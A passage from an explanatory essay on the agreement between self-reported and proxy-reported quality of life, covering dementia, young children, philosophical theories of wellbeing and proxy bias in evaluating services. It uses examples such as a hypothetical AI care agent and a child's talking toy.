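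One explanation is that the patients had got used to life without good teeth and only saw how bad it had been once it improved. But the method relies on memory. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method can separate changed standards from faulty recall. People who have just been through months of dental treatment may also assume that life was worse before it. Everyone received dentures in this phase of the trial, so Ring and colleagues had no untreated group whose memories they could compare with those of the treated patients.

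Adaptation might also explain why self-ratings in dementia often stay level as the illness advances. Conde-Sala, Turró-Garriga and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms on the quality of life*, followed 221 people with Alzheimer's disease near Barcelona for two years. The participants' memory and daily functioning got worse and their carers' QOL-AD ratings of them fell, but their self-ratings did not change significantly. Clare and Victor (2023), in *Living Well with Mild to Moderate Dementia*, also report stable scores for most people in a large British study. However, 94 of the 221 people in the Spanish study dropped out or died. They had been more impaired at the start, so the self-ratings of the people who declined most may be missing.

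### Unawareness of the illness

People with dementia may also rate their lives highly because they haven't noticed their decline. Doctors call this anosognosia. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* reports estimates that 20% to 80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia have it. The estimates probably vary so much because researchers measure it in different ways and at different stages of the disease.

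Unawareness affects some questions more than others. The QOL-AD asks people to rate their memory and their ability to do chores. Someone who rates both "excellent" when "fair" would be accurate scores four points too high, as large a difference as the usual gap between self-ratings and proxy ratings on that scale. On DEMQOL, someone who hasn't noticed any forgetting can truthfully say it doesn't worry them.

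In the Spanish study, people who were less aware of their difficulties rated their own lives higher, while their carers rated those lives lower. In an earlier study of 141 pairs, Conde Sala, Reñé Ramírez and colleagues (2013) found that the gap between the two ratings was wider when patients were less aware and less depressed, and when the carer was a woman. The full statistical model explained 48% of the variation in the gap.

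The evidence that unawareness causes much of the gap is partly circular. Both studies measured unawareness by giving patients and carers a questionnaire about the patient's difficulties and subtracting one score from the other. A pessimistic carer would make the patient look less aware and also widen the gap in quality-of-life ratings. *The Longitudinal Association between a Discrepancy Measure of Anosognosia* (2016) found that carers' answers to this questionnaire were associated with how burdened they felt.

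Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021), in *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?*, avoided this problem by measuring awareness without relying on carers. They asked 917 people in Britain about nine difficulties typical of dementia. The 83 people who acknowledged none averaged 41.0 on the QOL-AD, compared with 35.3 for another 103 who could name their diagnosis, knew that it came from a disease or changes in the brain, and expected it to get worse.

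This is a large difference, but few people were completely unaware. The average was 36.9 for the whole sample and 36.5 without those 83 people, so they raised it by only 0.4 points, about a tenth of the usual gap. Partial unawareness could add more, because anyone who acknowledged even one difficulty was excluded from the low-awareness group. Alexander and colleagues did not compare the self-ratings with carers' ratings of quality of life, so we can't tell from their study how much more.

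Depression seems to matter more than awareness to how people with early dementia rate their own quality of life. Woods, Nelis and colleagues (2014) studied 101 people with early dementia in *What contributes to a good quality of life in early dementia?* Depression correlated at −0.61 with their QOL-AD scores. Only two of five awareness measures were significantly related to the scores, with lower awareness linked to higher scores at correlations of 0.21 and 0.22. The link with awareness of memory problems disappeared once Woods and colleagues took depression into account.

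Awareness may still have an effect. Knowing that you are losing your memory could make you depressed, which could lower your rating. Alexander and colleagues also adjusted for depression and still found a link with awareness, but they only divided people into depressed and not depressed, so differences in mood within those groups could explain some of the remaining link. In *Awareness of disease and Quality of Life of People with Alzheimer's Disease*, Nogueira, Belfort and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern among 179 people in Brazil. The least aware group rated their quality of life highest but had the most severe depression.

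Unawareness therefore probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. In the QOL-ACC study, relatives gave lower ratings than the residents themselves did, even when the residents had no cognitive impairment. Self-ratings and proxy ratings also seem to depend on different things. *Investigation of the Factors Affecting Quality of Life* covered 73 people with Alzheimer's disease and found that depression and cognition predicted their self-ratings, while the ability to manage everyday tasks predicted their carers' ratings. A woman who needs help with shopping and cooking but is in good spirits could get two very different scores without either rater making a mistake.

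### Reliability as dementia advances

A simple check on a self-report is to ask the same questions again soon afterwards. Woods and colleagues report that QOL-AD scores are reliable over a week. Kinchin reports poorer results for the EQ-5D-5L in moderate to severe dementia, where the intraclass correlation (ICC) between two sets of answers falls below 0.6, a common minimum. These results come from different questionnaires, so we can't use them to tell how quickly reliability declines from one stage to the next.

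Answers that change can still be right. The EQ-5D asks about health today, and in Lewy body dementia a person's attention can vary greatly within hours. Someone who reports no anxiety on Monday and severe anxiety on Thursday may be right both times, though neither answer would be a good measure of their anxiety over the month.

To study how people arrive at their answers, Lay, Crocker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring older people's understanding of the QOL-ACC*, asked 44 residents of Australian care homes to think aloud while answering the QOL-ACC's six questions. Three researchers then checked the transcripts for mistakes without knowing the residents' scores on a memory and thinking test. One resident chose "all of the time" for getting around because that was how often they used a walker, but the question was about how well they could get around with any aids they needed.

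Residents with cognitive impairment had 32 problems answering the questions, compared with 18 among those without. Only residents with impairment needed help to keep going, and some of them lost track of the task or tried to answer every option. One person without impairment had no pain and was puzzled by a question about how well their pain was managed.

Lay and colleagues judged that four residents could not report reliably. All four scored below 20 out of 30 on the memory and thinking test. The researchers give the minimum score for reliable answers as 18 in one place and 20 in another. Neither figure is well supported, because only six residents had moderate impairment. One of those six answered with almost no problems, so a low score is a reason to check how someone is answering before deciding whether to use a proxy.

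The minimum score also depends on the questionnaire. Lay and colleagues cite a similar study that set it at 23 for the EQ-5D-5L. They also cite reports that people with scores as low as 10 can complete some dementia questionnaires with an interviewer's help.

### Children aged five to seven

Varni and colleagues analysed PedsQL answers from 8,591 children and concluded that children can report reliably from the age of five. Much of the evidence for this is internal consistency, which measures whether a child's answers to related questions fit together. Researchers usually want a value of at least 0.70. In American samples aged five to seven, most parts of the PedsQL had borderline values of 0.68 to 0.73, and the questions about school scored 0.59 to 0.63. Earlier Dutch research on six- and seven-year-olds found lower values, between 0.40 and 0.63.

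The way researchers collected the answers may explain some of the difference. Varni's team told parents to help their children with the questionnaire, while many studies in other countries used interviewers and kept parents out. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* compared the two approaches in 303 Dutch children. At home, a parent read the questions aloud to 197 children and wrote down their answers. At school, a trained psychology student did this for the other 106, with no parent present. Mothers and fathers also rated their child's quality of life.

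The table gives the correlations between the children's ratings and their parents' ratings.

| Part of life | Mother, at home | Mother, at school | Father, at home | Father, at school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.47 | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Social | 0.44 | −0.08 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| School | 0.54 | −0.13 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Physical | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0.44 | −0.23 |

When no parent was present, the children's ratings were almost unrelated to their parents' ratings. Children who answered at home rated their social, school and physical functioning 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than children who answered at school, although the parents' average ratings were similar in both groups. The home group's ratings were therefore closer to those of the parents, who tended to give higher ratings than the children.

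The paper suggests that parents helped their children understand the questions and remember the past month. This is plausible, because young children often base their answers on what has just happened. One five-year-old said she had trouble walking but none running, and explained that she had tripped in the schoolyard that day. A parent could have reminded her that she usually walks without trouble.

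But the parents may also have influenced the answers. Their instructions were to fill in their own form first, so a father might write that his son never had trouble making friends and then ask his son the same question. If the son said "almost always", the father might look surprised, ask again, or offer an example that pointed towards "never". The son might also want to please his father, or not want to admit to being lonely. All of this would bring the two ratings closer together without making the child's answer more accurate.

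Children's answers were somewhat more internally consistent at home (0.51 to 0.60) than at school (0.33 to 0.53), but the difference could be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't rule out copying, because parents' own answers were fairly consistent and a child who copied them would look more consistent too. A better test would be whether children agreed more with the parent who helped them than with the other parent, but the study only compared mothers with fathers.

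The two groups of children may also have already differed before they were tested. The researchers and schools chose the setting for each class for practical reasons, not at random, and the children tested at school were slightly younger. Being questioned at school by someone they barely knew could also have lowered their ratings.

The same problem can arise in dementia. Tyler, Paterson and Hutchinson (2025), in *Carers’ recognition of concurrent visual impairment in dementia*, found no significant differences between self-ratings and carers' ratings of sight problems in 48 pairs. Some carers had asked the questions and recorded the person's answers themselves, which may have inflated the agreement.

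When Danny turns five, the toy's maker could ask his father to read him the PedsQL questions and record his answers. If Danny's ratings matched his father's, the company would not know whether Danny had given his own opinion or his father's. There is less reason to doubt Ruth's old QOL-AD ratings in this way, because the interviewer is supposed to see the person alone.

### Making it easier to answer

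All the Dutch children used the simpler PedsQL scale with faces, and their answers to different questions still weren't very consistent, so a simpler scale isn't enough by itself. The scale can also miss small changes in how a child feels, because moving from "never" to "sometimes" on one of the five emotional questions changes the emotional score by 10 points out of 100.

Lay and colleagues note that dementia questionnaires often use pictures or easy-to-read wording to help people understand them. Their own study used a standard paper form and did not test either aid.

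The evidence for using interviewers is somewhat better. In the Australian care homes, the residents who lost track of the task did so on the first four questions and never on the last two, which suggests that some needed help getting started. Lay and colleagues think an interviewer could help more people with moderate impairment answer reliably, but they did not compare residents who had an interviewer with residents who did not. An interviewer does not guarantee consistent answers from young children, since the Dutch children at school had one and gave the less consistent answers.

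Parents could also help in a more controlled way. The Dutch paper recommends giving them short instructions on how to reword a question neutrally, keep the child focused on the period the question covers, and prompt the child's memory without suggesting an answer. It also recommends recording the help they give. Nobody has yet shown that these steps make the answers more accurate, but a record would let a researcher see when a parent had done more than read out the question.

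For people whose abilities vary during the day, Kinchin suggests shorter sessions when they think most clearly, or brief smartphone questions throughout the day. These proposals have no trial results to support them, and some people may find phones too hard to use. Asking only at the clearest times could also bias the results. A man might be alert and content in the mornings, when he would rate his life at 70, but frightened in the evenings, when he would rate it at 30. A researcher who visits only in the mornings will record 70. Asking him at both times would give a fairer picture if he can still answer in the evening. If he can't, the researcher needs someone else's account of his evenings or a method that doesn't depend on answers.

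## Whose judgement should count when the ratings differ

Two people can rate the same life differently without either being wrong about a fact, because they may agree about everything that happened in it and disagree only about how much each part matters. This differs from measuring a table, where two different lengths mean that at least one person has made a mistake.

In an invented example, Joan is 82 and has moderate dementia. She used to be a headteacher and read a novel a week. Now she sings along to the radio, enjoys her lunch, and believes that her husband, who died nine years ago, is at work and will be home for tea. When an interviewer asks about her life as a whole, Joan says it is "good". Her daughter Carol, who visits most days and knows all this, rates Joan's life as "poor".

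### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

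The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes hedonism as the view that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known defender, measured pleasure and pain by their duration and intensity. On this view, Carol is wrong if Joan enjoys most of her day. But Joan could be wrong too if she is terrified for two hours every night and has forgotten it by morning. Her rating of "good" leaves those hours out, and a night nurse may know more about them than she does.

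John Stuart Mill, also a hedonist, thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Carol could use this to argue that singing along to the radio doesn't make up for losing novels. But Mill left such comparisons to people who have experienced both. Joan has, but she may not remember novels well enough to compare them with the radio, and Carol, who has never had dementia, doesn't know what singing along is like for someone who has it.

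On a desire theory, the answer depends on which desires count. Joan now wants music, lunch and company, and she gets them. But for most of her life she wanted to think clearly and look after herself, and Parfit's definition includes desires from a person's whole life. Joan also wants her husband to come home, which will never happen. She forgets this wish by teatime and feels no disappointment, but on a desire theory, wellbeing depends on whether people get what they want, even if they never find out.

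Robert Nozick's "experience machine" gives some support to this. The machine would make you believe you were writing a great novel, or doing whatever else you most wanted to do. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to write the novel, not just believe they are writing it. Someone who agrees has a reason to think Joan's happiness about her husband is worth less than it would be if he were alive.

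Objective lists often include knowledge and friendship. Joan has lost a lot of knowledge, but she may have plenty of affection from her family and carers, so this kind of theory doesn't automatically support Carol. Critics call such lists elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which listed items benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Taking Joan to a lecture that bores her would then do her no good, even if she might once have learned a lot from it.

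Questionnaires also differ in what they measure. DEMQOL questions are mostly about feelings and worries, which is close to hedonism. EQ-5D scores include trouble with walking or washing whether or not the person minds, which is closer to an objective list. Joan's and Carol's ratings could therefore be close on one questionnaire and far apart on the other, even if neither changed her mind.

### The person before dementia

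Carol may be judging her mother's life by what her mother would have thought of it when she was a headteacher. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument for taking that earlier view seriously.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that we respect people's choices, even those that seem bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives around their own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. In his view, people with serious dementia can no longer shape their lives in this way, but the decisions they made earlier still count. He accepts that respecting a patient's autonomy could therefore mean withholding life-saving treatment that the patient now begs for, though he says there may be other reasons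 to give it.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, while critical interests are in achieving what you think makes a life good, such as raising your children well. His main example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, she had signed an advance directive (instructions for her future care) refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thought ignoring the directive would be crueller than following it.

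*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins, 2014) sets out the argument behind this. Dworkin assumes that critical interests matter more than experiential ones, and that someone at Margo's stage has only experiential interests of her own. But he holds that her earlier critical interests still belong to her, and that fulfilling them can benefit her even if she no longer understands them. He also judges a life as a whole, so a bad ending can spoil it, as a bad last scene can spoil a play. On these assumptions, letting Margo die would be best for her and would also respect her autonomy.

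The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), she argues that people's interests change as they lose abilities. People with dementia can't revise their earlier decisions to match, as competent people can, so Dresser wants courts to ask what serves the patient's interests now. One of her examples is Earle Spring, a 78-year-old with dementia who might have lived another five years on dialysis. He sometimes resisted the treatment. His wife and son said that he would have refused it if he were competent, and a Massachusetts court allowed the dialysis to stop. Dresser points out that the court cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and that his nurses had reportedly heard him say he wanted to live.

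Dresser (1995) replies to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia*, arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser (2018) adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that people often overestimate how much an illness will harm their wellbeing, so the directive may be based on a mistaken prediction.

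The main objection to Dresser is that she ignores too much of the person's life. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* repeats Nancy Rhoden's 1990 point that looking only at the present patient treats her as if she had never been competent. Dworkin also thought that we can do something for a person's sake after they have stopped caring about it. For example, we might preserve a sailor's beloved boat after his death.

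Hawkins doubts that old desires affect what is good for someone now. She imagines Fariya, who wants for years to publish her poems, then becomes a literary critic and is glad she never did. A friend who published them now would harm her. This is a good argument against counting every old desire, but Fariya changed her mind while she could still think it over. Margo lost the ability to hold her old view without ever rejecting it, so Dworkin can say that it still counts. Hawkins also leaves open whether respect for Margo requires following the directive even if dying would be bad for her.

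Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) disputes Dworkin's claims that people with dementia like Margo can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Jaworska separates two abilities that Dworkin combines, having values and acting on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Dworkin would say she has lost her autonomy, but Jaworska thinks that having values is enough and that whoever makes decisions for the woman should help her act on them.

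On Jaworska's view, if Joan still cares about being kind to the people around her, Carol should give that more weight than Joan's old love of independence. This argument applies to fewer people as dementia advances. Hawkins notes that Jaworska still lets past values decide once a person can no longer value anything. Ruth, who speaks only a few words a day, may be close to that point.

The dispute continues. Shelton and Geppert (2025) replied to a critic who said their work on feeding people with dementia had avoided it. *Navigating dementia and delirium* favours the judgement of Margo's earlier self.

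These arguments are mostly about whether to keep someone alive, and a questionnaire requires a much smaller judgement. Dworkin could agree that Margo had a lovely week, but his view shows that "How would she rate her life?" can mean two things. From the proxy-patient perspective, it means how Joan would answer today, which is probably "good". Courts use a different test, substituted judgement, based on what she would want in her present situation if she still had the capacity to decide. Joan the headteacher might well have said "poor". Carol could easily answer the second question when the form asks the first, as some of the Australian carers seem to have done.

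Even on Dworkin's view, Carol can't claim her mother's authority just by saying that her mother "would have hated this". Dworkin requires an actual past decision about the situation the person is now in, and says relatives' guesses about what would fit her character are not enough. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, gives proxies more freedom. He argues that if a directive is vague, they may judge the patient's whole life for themselves, including how the person she is now contributes to it.

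### Adapting or settling for less

In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled Americans. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because outsiders tend to assume that such lives are bad. It is a paradox only if the outsiders are right, and Dresser, for one, thinks they are often wrong. But nearly half of those interviewees did not rate their lives that highly, so nobody should assume that a disabled person is content.

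Other philosophers worry that people can become content with too little. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen cited a survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum concluded that governments should judge lives partly by what people can do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy and move around freely, because people who have never had these things may not miss them.

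Elizabeth Barnes replied in 2009 that it is circular to dismiss disabled people's ratings in this way. A critic who says disabled people like their lives only because they have adapted to something bad has already assumed that disability is bad. People who become disabled as adults have also lived both ways, which makes them better judges than most outsiders. This second reply is weaker for people with dementia, who may have forgotten what their lives used to be like.

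Sen had other evidence that the widows were deprived, so his case for doubting their answer did not depend only on disliking it. A proxy can look for the same kind of evidence. Suppose Joan has stopped asking to go into the garden because nobody ever took her, and now says that she doesn't mind. If Carol rates her life as "poor" for that reason, she has found a fixable problem that Joan's own rating would miss. Someone could test this by taking Joan outside for a few weeks and seeing whether she enjoys it. If Carol says "poor" because her mother can't read novels any more, there is no similar test.

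Trusting the higher rating doesn't always help the person either. Suppose a disabled man's own answers to the EQ-5D give a utility of 0.9 and his wife's answers about him give 0.5. A treatment that keeps him alive for ten more years in the same health is worth nine QALYs by his answers and five by hers. A cure that gives him perfect health for ten years he would otherwise live in his present state is worth one QALY by his answers and five by hers. Using his higher rating therefore strengthens the case for keeping him alive but weakens the case for curing him.

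### A child's future

A child can be happy and still be missing something important. In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults must protect some of the choices children will have when they grow up, such as what work to do or what religion to follow. One of his examples was a US Supreme Court case about Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about 14. The children might be content on the farm, but they would have less chance of becoming doctors or engineers.

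*Well-Being* describes a similar case, in which an orphan has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can now become a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to stay because he doesn't know what those lives are like. His choice is sincere, but he might have been happier as a gardener.

Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that nobody can keep every option open. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day gives up other things she might have become good at, while one who tries a new hobby every month may never become good at any. Parents have to choose, and a completely open future is not obviously the best one. Focusing on keeping options open also risks reducing childhood to preparation for adulthood. A happy afternoon is good for a six-year-old even if it does nothing for her at thirty, and for a child who is dying, the present may matter far more than any future career.

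A child's rating and a parent's rating can differ because the parent is thinking further ahead. Danny likes his talking toy. His father might agree that Danny enjoys it but worry that he isn't learning to play with other children. That would be a good reason to limit Danny's time with the toy, but not to lower his score on a questionnaire about the past month. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a low score meant that Danny was unhappy now or that his father was worried about Danny's future.

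Children's values matter even before they can make decisions. Jaworska's encyclopedia article gives the example of a child who doesn't understand a medical choice but loves painting or dancing, which one of the treatments might affect. The adult deciding for her should consider this, but it need not settle the matter, because children can also value things that would harm them. Hirsch (2023) makes a related argument about young children and people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, some of whom can express what is important to them without meeting the usual conditions for autonomy.

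People who have lost the ability to make decisions often leave some record of what they valued. But Danny's adult values don't exist yet, and how his father raises him will partly create them, so his father can't settle the question by asking what Danny will one day want.

### One standard or two reports

Many researchers treat the self-report as the standard and judge proxies by how closely they match it. This makes sense if quality of life is a person's own perception. It also guards against abandoning self-reports too early. Kinchin complains that health economists often switch to proxies as soon as someone receives a diagnosis such as Lewy body dementia, even though the person may be able to answer for years. If Joan can say how she feels, the diagnosis alone doesn't justify replacing her answer with Carol's.

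But a perception can leave out things that matter. On most of the theories above, Joan's "good" is evidence about her wellbeing but doesn't settle the question. Kinchin wants researchers to use the proxy's report to add to the person's own account, not to replace it. Kinchin gives a pooled ICC of about 0.36 when proxies try to answer as the person would and 0.26 when they give their own opinion. Both show poor agreement, so neither kind of proxy rating is a good substitute for the person's own.

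When the two reports conflict, it is better to report both scores than to average them, and then to decide which one suits the question. If Joan's answers come to 80 out of 100 and Carol's to 40, the average is 60, a score that neither of them gave. Averaging is also a choice about whose judgement matters, because it gives both scores equal weight. On how Joan has felt this week, her own answer should usually come first, as long as she understands the question. Carol's account should count for more on things that Joan can't remember, or on her safety when using the stove.

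### What more data could settle

Some disagreements would disappear if both raters had better information. When care home residents and staff disagree about whether the residents can wash and dress themselves, a researcher could watch the residents try and find out who is right. Whether Joan has bad nights and whether she would enjoy the garden are also matters of fact. Danny's father could learn from long-term studies whether children who talk to toys for an hour a day find it harder to make friends.

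Other disagreements would remain. Joan and Carol could both watch a complete recording of Joan's week and still disagree about whether it was a good one, because Carol thinks a happy but false belief about a dead husband is worth less than a true one. More data wouldn't settle whether the headteacher's wishes still count, or how much of a child's present happiness is worth giving up for the adult he will become. Researchers can find out how many people would side with Carol, but the majority could be wrong, as on any other moral question.

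## Whether proxy ratings show that a service works

A relative who always rates a person's life ten points too low can still notice when it improves, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy will still show that someone has lost three. Anyone testing a drug, a care home or an AI agent mostly needs to know about changes, so a constant bias may do little harm. The bigger problem is that a service can affect the proxy as well as the person.

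### Wellbeing, relief and belief

Suppose a service changes the person's wellbeing by t. In the rating equation, subtracting the proxy's earlier rating from the later one gives:

change in rating = b × t + c × change in the proxy's own state + d × change in the proxy's beliefs + change in error

A proxy's general gloominess doesn't affect the difference between two ratings as long as the same person gives both and is equally gloomy each time, because it lowers both ratings by the same amount.

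Suppose Ruth's wellbeing rises by 10 points after the AI agent takes over her care arrangements. Helen's b is 0.5, so this adds 5 points to her rating. Helen also stops spending her evenings on the phone to care agencies, and her own quality of life rises by 8 points. Her c is 0.3, so that adds 2.4 points. Her trust in the agent adds another 3, so her rating rises by 10.4 points in total. This is close to Ruth's actual gain, but only by luck, as the other rows of the table show.

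| True change in Ruth's wellbeing | Effect of wellbeing on the rating | Effect of relief and trust | Change in Helen's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +5 | +5.4 | +10.4 |
| 0 | 0 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| −10 | −5 | +5.4 | +0.4 |

An agent that did nothing for Ruth would seem to help her, and one that harmed her would seem harmless.

A service can also lower ratings by telling the proxy more. If Ruth has refused lunch twice a week for years, and Helen first learns this from the agent's weekly summary, Helen may give a lower rating even though nothing has changed for Ruth.

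Before-and-after ratings also can't show what would have happened without the service. If Ruth's dementia would have cost her 10 points this year and the agent prevented all of it, her wellbeing would stay level and the agent would seem useless. Researchers deal with this by giving the service to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. On average:

difference between the groups = b × t + c × effect of the service on proxies' own state + d × effect of the service on proxies' beliefs

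The group that gets the service and the group that doesn't have about the same share of gloomy proxies and of people in decline, so those influences cancel out when the two are compared. Proxies' relief at having the service and their belief that it works still affect the comparison, because they arise in only one group.

Even when relief and belief are zero, a b of 0.5 halves the apparent benefit. If the noise in the ratings stays the same, a trial then needs four times as many people to detect the effect. A small trial that finds no change in proxy ratings is therefore weak evidence that a service failed.

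### Do ratings follow real changes?

A rating is responsive if it changes when the person's wellbeing changes. Staff ratings in care homes seem to respond at least to changes in health that other people can see. *Proxy reports on the EQ-5D-5L in residential aged care facilities* (Dao, Keramat and colleagues, 2026) used data on 281 Australian residents from a year-long trial of reducing medicines. Staff ratings on the EQ-5D-5L changed along with residents' thinking, physical functioning, frailty and behavioural symptoms.

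This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that staff would notice if a resident became less lonely. Raters also agreed much more closely on the overall utility (ICC 0.74 at the start and 0.66 a year later) than on the separate headings (kappa 0.21 to 0.43). Dao and colleagues advise against using proxies' answers to the separate headings to evaluate care. That would rule out using proxies' answers to the anxiety question alone to test a service meant to make residents less anxious.

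Parents' ratings of change may be more useful for younger children than for older ones. In *Children and Adult Perceptions of Childhood Asthma*, Guyatt, Juniper and colleagues (1997) followed 52 children with asthma, aged 7 to 17. They concluded that parents and children under 11 give doctors complementary information about whether the asthma has improved, but parents of older children add little to what the children report themselves.

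People with dementia and their proxies may report a benefit at different times. Orrell, Aguirre and colleagues (2014) tested weekly group sessions of discussion and mental activities in *Maintenance Cognitive Stimulation Therapy for Dementia*. All 236 participants had completed a seven-week course, and half then continued for another 24 weeks. At three months, proxies rated the quality of life of those who continued significantly higher than that of those who stopped. The participants' own ratings showed a significant benefit at six months. A trial that used only one kind of rating at one of those times could have missed the benefit. The pattern could also be partly luck, since the trial tested several outcomes at two times.

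The two ratings differed more clearly in a Dutch study of Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder caused by lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. It severely damages memory, and many patients have little insight into their illness. In *Validity and Sensitivity to Change of a Self-Report Quality of Life Measure*, Rensen, de Waal-Gordijn and Kessels (2025) studied 116 patients living in care homes. The patients and the professional caregivers who knew them best rated the same ten aspects of the patients' lives. The caregivers' ratings were significantly higher on four aspects and about the same on the rest, unlike the usual pattern in dementia.

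About five months later, 58 of the patients and their caregivers repeated the ratings. The patients' ratings had not changed significantly on any aspect, but the caregivers reported improvement on five. The table gives the averages for those five, on a scale from 0 to 3 where higher is always better.

| Aspect of life | Patients, first and second rating | Caregivers, first and second rating |
|---|---|---|
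| Relationship with caregivers | 2.3, 2.3 | 2.0, 2.3 |
| Autonomy | 2.2, 2.2 | 2.1, 2.5 |
| Restlessness | 2.2, 2.2 | 2.0, 2.2 |
| Social isolation | 1.5, 1.4 | 2.0, 2.2 |
| Feeling at home | 2.0, 2.1 | 2.2, 2.6 |

The caregivers may have been right. The homes specialised in Korsakoff's syndrome, and some of them used the questionnaire in their half-yearly treatment reviews, so staff may have acted on the problems it revealed. Rensen and colleagues suggest that patients with such poor memories might not notice or remember the improvements.

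But the patients may have been right that little had changed. The caregivers were rating the results of their own work, and after a treatment review they had reason to expect progress. They may also have learned from the first round and corrected a mistake about relationships and restlessness, where their ratings rose to exactly the level the patients had given all along. That doesn't explain their ratings of social isolation and feeling at home, which started out more positive than the patients' and then moved further away.

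Without a comparison group, the study can't separate these possibilities. It also didn't test whether the caregivers' ratings changed significantly more than the patients'. One set of changes can be significant and the other not, even when they differ only slightly. There probably was a real difference for autonomy, where the caregivers' average rose by 0.4 and the patients' stayed level. Someone who had not provided the care could have counted how often patients went out or made their own decisions, which would at least have shown whether the patients' daily lives had changed.

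### When proxies know about the treatment

Hoover and Milich (1994), in *Effects of Sugar Ingestion Expectancies on Mother-Child Interactions*, found that mothers' beliefs changed their ratings of their sons even though none of the boys had received an active treatment. The researchers recruited boys aged five to seven whose mothers thought that sugar affected their behaviour, and gave every boy a drink with an artificial sweetener. They told some of the mothers, chosen at random, that their sons had just had a large dose of sugar, and told the others that the drink was a placebo. The mothers who were told about the sugar rated their sons as significantly more hyperactive.

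Those mothers also stayed physically closer to their sons and tended to criticise them more. A parent's belief about a treatment can therefore affect the child as well as the rating, which makes the effect of the belief harder to separate from the effect of the treatment. If a father trusts Danny's talking toy and is more relaxed with him as a result, Danny may really be happier, though not because of anything the toy did.

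Trials of treatments for ADHD give some idea of how large such effects might be. For *Nonpharmacological Interventions for ADHD* (2013), Sonuga-Barke, Brandeis and colleagues pooled randomised trials twice, first using ratings from whoever was closest to the treatment, often a parent who had taken part in it, and then using ratings from people who probably didn't know which children had been treated. The table gives the improvement in symptoms as a standardised mean difference (SMD).

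| Treatment | Raters closest to the treatment | Probably blinded raters |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural treatment, such as training for parents | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Computer training of memory and attention | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Neurofeedback (learning to control brain activity) | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Fatty acid supplements | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Removing artificial food colours | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The effects of the three psychological treatments shrank by at least half and were no longer statistically significant, while the two dietary effects remained significant. Trials can easily keep parents unaware of what is in a capsule or a biscuit, so even the ratings closest to the dietary treatments often came from blinded parents. *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues, 2025) later reported an even more negative result for neurofeedback, with an SMD of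 0.04 across pooled, probably blinded ratings.

Expectation may not explain the whole 0.38 difference between 0.40 and 0.02. The blinded rater was often a teacher, and a child whose parents have learned new methods may behave better at home but no differently at school. In *Behavioral Interventions in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Daley, van der Oord and colleagues (2014) looked more closely at the behavioural treatments. Raters who were probably blinded still reported better parenting and fewer conduct problems (SMD 0.31 for conduct), so they were able to notice some changes. Expectation may also affect ratings of quality of life more or less than it affects the symptom ratings used in these trials.

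Blinding proxies can stop their belief in a treatment from biasing their ratings, but they may still give higher ratings because the treatment makes their own lives easier. The trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was double-blind, so patients, their carers and the doctors assessing them weren't told who had the drug. Cohen, van Dyck and colleagues (2023) report in *Lecanemab Clarity AD* that after 18 months, patients' own scores had fallen 49% less on the EQ-5D-5L and 56% less on the QOL-AD with the drug than with a placebo. Their carers' sense of burden had risen 38% less. If carers who feel less burdened give higher ratings, proxy ratings would exaggerate the drug's benefit to patients even if carers didn't know who was taking it. Some carers may have guessed, since reactions to the infusion were more common with the drug.

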